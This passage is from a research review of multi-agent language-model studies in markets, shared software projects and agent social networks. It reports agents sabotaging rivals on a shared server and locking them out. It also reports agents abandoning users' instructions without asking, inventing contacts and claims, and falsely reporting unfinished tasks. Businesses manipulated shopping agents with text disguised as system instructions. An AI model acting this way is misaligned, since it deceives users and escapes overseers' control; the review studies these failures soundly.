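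Some of these sensitivities are legitimate findings. Real networks differ in how many like-minded people they connect, so researchers can use a result that changes with the network to learn where it applies. A result that changes when a persona is laid out as a table instead of a paragraph is an artefact of the software, because the layout corresponds to nothing in real people. Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for separating the two cases, covering the agents, their interactions and the wider environment.

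They also ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests ideas, stronger evidence when it supports a claim about causes, and the strongest when it supports advice to policymakers. Emergence World has enough evidence to suggest ideas, but Akkil and colleagues go as far as policy advice when they recommend that safety certification test models in representative mixtures. The recommendation may well be right, and the game experiments support it better than the town simulations do, but the town simulations varied only the model, not the prompts, roles or rules.

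### Populations that vary too little

The results of these simulations can change with small details, and their agents may also be too similar to one another. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to act like an average person. Training rewards a model for predicting common text, which makes unusual behaviour rarer in its output than among humans. Giving agents different personas does not guarantee that they will act differently.

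One example is a game in which each player picks a number and tries to come closest to two thirds of the group's average. GPT-4 most often chose 33, 50 and 66, as humans did, but it chose other numbers much less often than humans did. Checking only the most common answers would have missed this difference.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with data or published findings on humans, and all of these checked average behaviour. Only nine checked how much it varied, and seven of those found less variation than among humans. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions where individual differences should matter a lot, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the variation.

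This criticism applies less to Emergence World because it studies AI agents for their own sake, not as substitutes for people. If ten Claude agents approve nearly everything, that is still a valid finding about Claude agents. Wu and colleagues' argument does matter for forecasting how a mixed population will behave. Four models may produce only about four typical ways of reacting, however many agents there are, so the outcome may depend heavily on which model gets which role.

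Wu and colleagues also argue that groups of similar individuals tend to behave predictably, so a simple calculation can often replace the simulation. This holds for the naming game in large groups, but not for CoordX World, where one agent's acts could provoke the next.

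## Trials in marketplaces and shared software projects

In December 2025, AI agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. Software gave the agents turns in random order on Slack, an office messaging service, where they could list items, make offers and close deals. Once trading began, no human could intervene or approve a deal.

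Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

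The four markets also show how much luck affects such trading. Agents made 782 deals across them, but only 161 items sold in more than one market. Even if all 161 had sold in all four, well over a hundred other items must have sold in only one. The number of deals may have varied less than which items sold, since the other three markets averaged 199 deals, close to the real market's 186.

Some of what the agents did would have been hard to predict from the interviews. One employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, excused a late reply by claiming to have just moved house. Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a human on the internet.

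### What a weaker agent cost its user

The table shows the estimated effects of having Opus instead of Haiku and of telling an agent to bargain aggressively, as some employees did. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
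|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 (p = 0.001) | – |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The model's effects are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the average person took part in between five and six deals. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

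When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. The buyer's model probably explains less than half of this $5.55 gap, because its estimated effect on the price of the same item is $2.45. The rest may reflect which items were sold. Opus may also do especially well against Haiku, but the calculation behind the table cannot show this because it gives each side's model one fixed effect and has no interaction term. Anthropic adds that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, since it randomly assigned the models but not the deals.

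Much of Opus's price advantage depends on the other side using a weaker model. In a deal between two Opus agents, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 nearly cancel, so the price should be about the same as between two Haiku agents. In a mixed market, the expected price of the same item varies by about $5 depending on which model represents each side. Giving everyone Opus would remove this source of variance but would not make everyone richer.

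The employees did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair and each end meant unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 of them preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

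Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off, but the evidence for this is suggestive and limited. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for a significant result, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. The fairness averages could also hide a disadvantage if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, because the ratings of a person who overpaid for one item and sold another for too little would average near the middle.

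Project Deal is good evidence that differences in capability matter. Because the models were randomly assigned, differences in the people, their goods or their instructions cannot easily explain the gap between the models, and people wanted to trade the items. The project is weak evidence about differences between makers, because Opus and Haiku come from the same company and presumably share much of their training. Another maker's agents might haggle more, refuse certain requests or interpret an offer differently, even if they were equally capable. The participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, and at least one told Claude that he wanted to come across as nice. Companies competing for customers might give their agents harsher instructions.

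### Bargaining instructions and missing information

Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent wrote its listings and offers in that voice.

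This trial alone does not establish Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The p-values imply wide margins of error. Aggressive instructions could have changed an item's chance of selling by anything from −8 to +18 percentage points, and could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for a tough negotiator may have differed from the others in what they owned or wanted. Anthropic cites an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' performance.

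*Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, gives better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. As in Project Deal, all the agents were Claude, so the result does not show whether agents from different makers behave differently.

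The sequel also measured how well agents knew what their users wanted. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it equals a rank correlation of only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded.

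Project Deal had a similar problem when one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An agent can negotiate consistently and still produce results its user would not have predicted. Better models may not help much if the interview did not include the right question.

### Customers who take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in a market built at Microsoft. The customers and businesses were simulated, and the researchers could calculate the best possible result. In the larger of two versions, 100 assistant agents shopped for customers among 300 restaurants or contractors, which had their own agents. If a customer wanted a certain dish and outdoor seating, for example, the assistant could search for the dish by menu but had to ask restaurants about the seating before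 accepting an offer and paying.

The benefit to a customer was

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, V is the value to the customer of getting everything they need, and F is 1 if the purchase provides all of it and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items, so if a dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who needs outdoor seating and pays $10 for the dish gains $12 if the restaurant has it and loses $10 if it doesn't. Welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

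Bansal and colleagues ran each test five times. When assistants received the three best matches for their customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when assistants had to search for themselves, but the leading models still did better than a buyer who took the cheapest place with the right menu. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did badly in both cases because its agents often stopped before paying or bought far too much. The smaller but newer Qwen3-4B did much better, so neither maker nor size reliably predicted performance.

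In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to reason as little as possible, so its result may understate what it can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better choices.

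GPT-4o coped best with long lists but was among the easiest models to manipulate, so a host who used the ranking from one test to predict the other would have been wrong. When a business filled its description with false credentials, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions, GPT-4o and two small open models often paid that business more, and sometimes bought only from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

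All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and in most cases hardly ever chose the third. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors, but even then they took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Yet when three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Testing only for bias by list position would not have revealed the much larger bias toward offers that arrived first.

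This tendency may help explain why more choice did harm. An assistant with a long list may contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first. The tendency also makes part of the market predictable, because fast businesses will win customers from slower ones even if their offers are worse. Bansal and colleagues compared markets run on different models but did not mix makers within a market. Since models from every maker had the same bias, mixing them would probably not remove it, just as mixing model families does not remove the shared part of trading errors.

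### Building a game together

In a market, an agent can drop a bad negotiation and try another partner, but on a shared software project, one agent's changes can stop everyone else's work from fitting together. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Every swarm ran on one of five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

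To add its work to the game, an agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. The researchers measured the share of pull requests that agents merged, and how much agents worked on the same files. For each agent and file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is the average of this proportion over its files, weighted by the proportion of each file that the agent wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90 percent of one file and 20 percent of another, its score is

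(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.23

A score near 0 means an agent keeps to its own files, and a score near 1 means it mostly makes small additions to other agents' files.

The model generations coordinated very differently. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few. The changes often conflicted, and agents then abandoned them. The problem grew with the size of the swarm, so a trial with ten agents would have understated it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

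Anthropic also tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, but all three described ways of organising people. A precise technical rule about who may edit which file might have had more effect.

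All the games were bad, whatever the prompt. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players, and their interfaces were almost impossible to understand. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents avoided conflicts, not that they built a game worth playing. It could mislead a host who wanted real collaboration, since agents can achieve a high merge rate by hardly working together.

Each of these swarms ran on a single model, so it is unclear how well agents with different habits would share a repository. Agents that keep to their own files and rarely conflict with each other might conflict more often with agents that edit freely. A host could not predict this from the two same-model merge rates, because whether changes conflict depends on what both agents do.

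### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Conflict is harder to avoid when users want different things from the same system. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite a Python program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. The experiment was inspired by behaviour the researchers had seen in real use, and they ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

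With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was following its own instructions. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Their tactics included revoking each other's access, running programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguising their own code as someone else's. Some were reluctant to go further. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, and weighed the harm to colleagues who might be real against an endless struggle that would make the system unusable.

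An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. Otherwise it remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or remained unsettled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

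Mythos 5's final outcomes were very predictable. Whether a run ended in a truce had a between-run variance of about 0.02 (0.98 × 0.02), compared with a maximum of 0.25. But agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and in some episodes they settled the conflict by force and then reversed it. A host who checked only the final state would miss this behaviour, even though a lockout can do lasting damage on a server that real customers use. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

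The truces varied. In many, agents apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, agents instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents, two of the three, then abandoned their users' instructions without asking them.

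Capability helped more on tasks with a correct answer. Anthropic also split the evidence for a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time on every model. Most of these models could therefore solve the problem, but their groups failed to bring out or trust what only one member knew. Testing single agents would have shown almost no difference between the models.

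All three agents in each conflict over the server ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how agents from different makers would settle one. A mixed group could do worse than the average of its models, because a truce requires everyone's agreement while a single agent can lock the others out. One agent that behaves like Opus 4.6 might be enough to prevent a truce between two that behave like Mythos 5. A mixed group could also do better than average, since an agent that explains the conflict early could stop the others from assuming bad intent. Researchers could test this by running the experiment with every combination of models, as Huynh and colleagues did with pairs of models in their game.

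## Observation of agents on open networks

In Project Deal, Anthropic chose the models, assigned them at random and stopped the trading after a week. On the open internet, nobody plans the mix of models. Owners choose their agents' models and instructions and change both whenever they like, and some agents run for months. Observers can therefore catch failures that no experimenter thought to test for, but they cannot rerun events or hold conditions fixed. They also often cannot tell which model wrote a post, or whether a human did.

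### The AI Village

The AI Village is halfway between a trial and an open network, because its organisers know which models take part. Sage, which runs the website AI Digest, has operated it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a group chat with the others. Staff set a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity or gaining newsletter subscribers. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek had joined by the end of that year and worked on 16 goals.

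Staff stepped in when agents seemed to give up, told them to stop sending unsolicited emails, and removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spread false information for months. In the first months, members of the public could also write in the chat. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) classes the human role as set-up only, which omits these interventions. It puts the cost at about $50,000 a year.

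Tekofsky describes clear differences between makers. Claude agents led on nearly every goal but exaggerated their successes. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and blamed faults in its computer. However, the Village runs only one agent per model, and each agent keeps its memory, so a habit may come from the model or from an early accident that the agent wrote down. Gemini 2.5 Pro had logged repeated errors in its memory, which made it more likely to treat the next misclick as another fault. A second Gemini agent with an empty memory would help separate the two explanations.

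Two episodes show agents influencing one another. While the group was organising an event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. In a contest to play the most games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When Sage repeated the contest without the shared chat, agents kept playing the first game they tried. The contest is better evidence than the contact list because it has a comparison, though a small one.

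Tekofsky also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. In 64 of them, about one in 1,700, an agent stated that it would make something up and then did. That count greatly understates how often the agents said false things. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others, and most of these emails contained invented claims about partnerships or how widely people used the agents' products. A monitor that looked only for stated intent would have missed many such falsehoods.

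In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky measured the style of chat messages from 12 agents over 24 weeks. GPT-4o was among the most positive, o3 had an unusually varied vocabulary for the amount it wrote, and GPT-5 used the longest sentences and no contractions. Six of the 12 agents ran on OpenAI models, so OpenAI models would lead on all three measures by chance one time in eight. Each measure also had a different leader, so an observer could not have predicted an agent's style from knowing that it came from OpenAI.

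Averages can also hide the events that matter most. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help in which it described itself as trapped, but its share of negative language over the whole period was barely higher than o3's. The peak appears only when that share is plotted over time.

### When new models replace old ones

Some faults disappeared within months as Sage brought in newer models. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals in favour of spreadsheets or invented resources by the end of 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. In one chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8.

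Other habits changed form in newer models. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, recalls that GPT-4o kept going idle and GPT-4.1 kept repeating itself. GPT-5.4 did neither, but spent its time repeatedly searching the Village's history. Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on other networks were having circular conversations and listed the threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it rewrote the list as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". An observer who knew the earlier models might have guessed that a GPT agent would drift into busywork and a Gemini agent would dramatise a minor problem, but such family traits are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict.

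The group's results were even harder to predict from its members' abilities. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but $510 in 2026, when the models were far more capable. By then, humans could no longer write in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week on networks for AI agents, and they aimed most of their publicity at other agents, who were unlikely to donate. On one blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, so a study of that platform would mostly have measured a single agent.

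Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined the 2026 fundraiser in its last days. It soon began posting repeatedly on agents' message boards and then waiting, as the other agents did. This looks like normative drift, but no one observed Kimi pursuing the same goal alone, so it might have behaved this way without the other agents' influence.

### Moltbook's crowds and silences

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, and most run on the OpenClaw software. At regular intervals, OpenClaw has the agent fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it, which may involve reading the feed and commenting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that only 1.5 percent of agents name a model in their profile, and 89 percent of those name Claude. The population is probably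 very mixed, but nobody can compare the agents by maker because so few name their model.

The size of Moltbook is uncertain. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, describe a public dataset that they collect by querying the site continuously without posting. Other researchers built their own collections, which differ in size. Zerhoudi and colleagues have 1.3 million posts up to 9 March. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, have about 7.9 million up to 17 February, and Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, have 3.0 million up to mid-June. The collections evidently cover different parts of the site, so a finding is more believable when it appears in several of them.

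The studies do agree that attention was very unequal. For the first 12 days, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posts and 0.99 for upvotes, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one member has everything. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's activity and its karma, the site's reputation score, and the agent with the most karma had written four posts.

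*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that activity on Moltbook is unequally distributed and attention fades over time, much as in human communities. Exchanges between individual agents, however, differ from those between people. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 3.3 percent of contacts went both ways, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. In 86 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Half of all first comments arrived within a minute, and 93 percent of agents with at least five actions had gone silent before the last two days of the study.

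Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no lasting leaders among the agents. They calculated each agent's influence every day with PageRank, which gives a high score to agents that attract comments from other high-scoring agents, and the top agents kept changing. When the researchers posted questions asking which users were influential, the answers did not converge, and agents often named users or posts that did not exist.

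### Whether agents corrected one another

Zhang and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy. They looked for comments that challenged an earlier one, for example by asking for a source, and followed what happened next.

| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
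| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges after which the author returned and addressed the problem | 34.4% | 0.4% |

Part of the gap in replies is due to measurement error. The researchers found challenges by searching for phrases, and only 22 percent of the matches on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66 percent on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap from about 33-fold to about 11-fold.

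To find out why agents did not answer challenges, Zhang and colleagues presented challenges directly to four models and varied what each model could see. GPT-5.4 responded with a clarification, correction or similar repair 41 percent of the time when it saw the text of the challenge, and 8 percent when it did not. A comment of the same length on a related topic that challenged nothing did not increase repairs, so the model was reacting to the disagreement. Telling the models that a reply existed had less effect, and it slightly reduced repairs in one of them. The agents on Moltbook could probably correct themselves but rarely saw the criticism. That does not explain the entire gap, because GPT-5.4 still made some repairs under the worst conditions, while the same phrase search found no direct repairs on Moltbook.

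Other studies report signs of norms. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts contained language that prompts action, and that these posts attracted a larger share of cautionary replies. But they used keywords to identify both, counting posts that contained words such as "run" or "use" and replies that contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Posts with instructions may be about software more often, and words like "unsafe" and "risky" are common in discussions of software.

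*MoltNet* (2026) studied reactions to an event in which agents flooded many communities at once with machine-readable posts for creating a digital token. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of 30 flooded communities that discussed the event, and in 30 of 60 that discussed it without having been flooded. This is better evidence of disapproval, but a community needed only one complaint to count, and the difference between 70 and 50 percent could be due to chance. Complaints can also do little to enforce a norm if, as Zhang and colleagues found, their targets almost never come back to read them.

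The evidence on shared vocabulary is equally thin. MoltNet found recurring types of post in 130 of 189 communities. But *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* tested whether popular words stayed popular in 20 communities and found no statistically significant persistence in any of them. All 20 results pointed toward persistence, so the communities may have had a weak tendency to keep using the same words that the test could not confirm.

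### Whether contact changed them

Li and colleagues tested for influence in two ways. First, they divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether the next ten resembled the agent's popular posts more than its unpopular ones. The next ten did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Second, they compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were.

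Lai and colleagues followed agents for longer and did find change. They represented posts and comments as points in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Texts that one agent wrote in the same week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. Agents became more repetitive over their first four weeks, as the average distance between texts an agent wrote in the same week fell by 0.013 a week, or nearly 3 percent.

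The evidence that agents became more like each other is much weaker. The distance from an agent's texts to the nearest texts by other agents fell by 0.0024 a week, less than 1 percent of its average. When Lai and colleagues compared older and newer agents within the same week, which rules out changes to the site as the cause, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Only 45 percent of agents moved closer to the others. An agent could also become repetitive by rereading its own notes, without influence from other agents.

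A change in an agent's behaviour after some weeks on Moltbook may also come from its owner. One owner told Lai and colleagues that his agent, which wrote about affordable food, had begun repeating itself, so he widened its subject to include finance. Of 53 owners who answered a survey, 50 had changed their agent's set-up.

### How much was human

*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that owners write files specifying an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some humans bypassed the check for agents to run spam campaigns. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a human may prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 percent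 that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as the agents' supposed religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li supports the method with evidence from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, far more than usual. However, this shows only that the owners were paying attention, since they may have reconnected their agents and then left them alone.

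Irregular timing can have other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study, and took it as a sign of automation because many actions came less than a second apart. On 5 February, during Li's study, Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would have scored about 1.2 and counted as human-influenced without any human involvement. The 54.8 percent figure therefore probably overestimates direct prompting, although the files that owners write influence every agent.

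A few operators had a large effect on the totals. Li found that four accounts produced 32 percent of all comments in his data. After Moltbook intervened, the share of activity from accounts of this kind fell to 0.5 percent. Any average taken before then is heavily weighted toward those four accounts.

The site's operators also steered agents, through the shared checklist and rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat changes to these files as natural experiments. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. The researchers attribute the drop to the rule, but new agents still averaged 3.6 posts, above the limit, while their other actions fell to about 0.4, far below what the rule allowed. Within days of the change, the whole site had shifted from commenting to mass posting, which may account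 for much of the drop.

### Live agents under pressure

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a much smaller group, which they observed for two weeks in February 2026. The six OpenClaw agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished, although some attempts to mislead them failed.

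Unsafe practices and damaging claims about people also passed from one agent to another. Such conduct may persist because agents could edit their own memory and instruction files, which the software feeds back to the model at every turn. Something an agent picks up in a conversation can therefore remain after the conversation ends. In Vaid's coding experiments, starting with a fresh agent removed most of the tendency to cheat, but here a host would also have to restore the files.

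Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, and humans initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do. It also provides little evidence about how agents from different makers interact, because agents mostly met others running on the same model. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

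### Crawlers that overloaded small sites

Willis and colleagues cite a case in which crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, competed to collect language-model training data from small code-hosting sites. Together, the crawlers sent so many requests that some sites went down, as they might under a deliberate attack.

This is a real example of the overloaded service from the first section. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a crawler can follow fixed rules without using a language model. The companies' incentives may be the cause, since each company gains from its own downloads while the site bears the load. If so, replacing the crawlers with well-behaved agents would help only if their owners told them to limit their downloads.

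### Conventions and conformity outside the laboratory

Moltbook has not produced clear conventions, whereas groups in the laboratory naming game soon settled on a shared name. The two results are compatible because Moltbook, unlike the game, does not reward agents for using the same words, and most of its agents never return to see how others replied. However, the lack of clear conventions on Moltbook counts against the idea that agents will develop them merely because many agents are in one place.

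In the field, agents' conformity depends on what they see. In the AI Village, every agent reads the same chat, and a false claim there misled the whole group. On Moltbook, criticism rarely reached the agents it was aimed at, and agents hardly reacted to it, but models responded readily when Zhang and colleagues showed it to them. This fits the cascades that Baumann and Starnini studied, in which agents seldom shared a post until they could see that enough of their contacts had shared it.

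Li and colleagues' second test is harder to reconcile with laboratory results, since an agent that comments on a post should have read it. That is doubtful on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues' software detected no argumentative link between 65 percent of comments and what they replied to. The test also looked for effects on an agent's next twenty posts, whatever their subject. Laboratory studies of conformity usually repeat the same question immediately, and an agent might well conform on that question without changing what it writes about later.

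None of these observations shows whether makers affect conformity. Moltbook doesn't show which model each agent runs, and the Village has only one agent per model. Zhang and colleagues propose running the same models on a site with Reddit-style threads, which would separate the effect of the platform from that of the agents. If the researchers also recorded each agent's model, and gave some groups a single model and others a mixture, they could test whether makers matter too.

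## Training agents before they meet

Agents on open networks regularly have to deal with agents built by other companies. Engineers studied the problem of working with unfamiliar agents long before today's language models existed. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues named it ad hoc teamwork and asked how to build an agent that works well with capable teammates it has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. An early trial took place at the 2013 RoboCup robot football competition, where organisers formed teams from players that different research groups had programmed.

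In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a related problem, zero-shot coordination. Designers separately train agents for games in which all players share one score. The designers are allowed to agree on a general training method, but not on moves or signals for a particular game. Their agents then play together without practice. A maker can work on ad hoc teamwork alone, by preparing its agent for whatever partners it meets, while zero-shot coordination also lets makers work on the problem together if they can agree on a method.

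### Why copies develop private conventions

Developers often train game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game that shows why agents trained this way can fail with unfamiliar partners. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal to Bob without losing points by turning a lamp on or leaving it off. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can instead end the game, which earns the pair a point or less.

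Two copies that practise together can learn that "on" means cat, and from then on they score 10 every time. They could equally well have learned that it means dog. Which meaning they learn depends on chance events early in training, and further practice does not change it because the copies always agree.

An agent trained separately may have learned the opposite code. If p is the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice intends, signalling earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, which is zero when p is 50 percent. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so Alice should signal only if she is more than 75 percent sure that Bob shares her code.

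Huynh and colleagues point out another reason that good results among copies are weak evidence of adaptability: a group of copies that respond to the stakes can play exactly like a group of copies that follow a fixed rule. Researchers could tell the two apart only by changing the partners or the stakes.

### A cross-play table

Researchers record how well agents work together in a cross-play table, which has a cell for every pairing. The scores below are invented.

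| | Partner from maker A | Partner from maker B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from maker A** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent from maker B** | 4 | 10 |

Each maker tests its agent with copies of itself, gets a score of 10 and might expect the same in use. In a large population with equal numbers of the two agents, half of all random pairs are mixed and score only 4, so the average score is 7, with a standard deviation of 3 across pairs. If there are m equally common makers and every mixed pair scores 4, the average is 4 + 6/m, or 5.5 for four makers.

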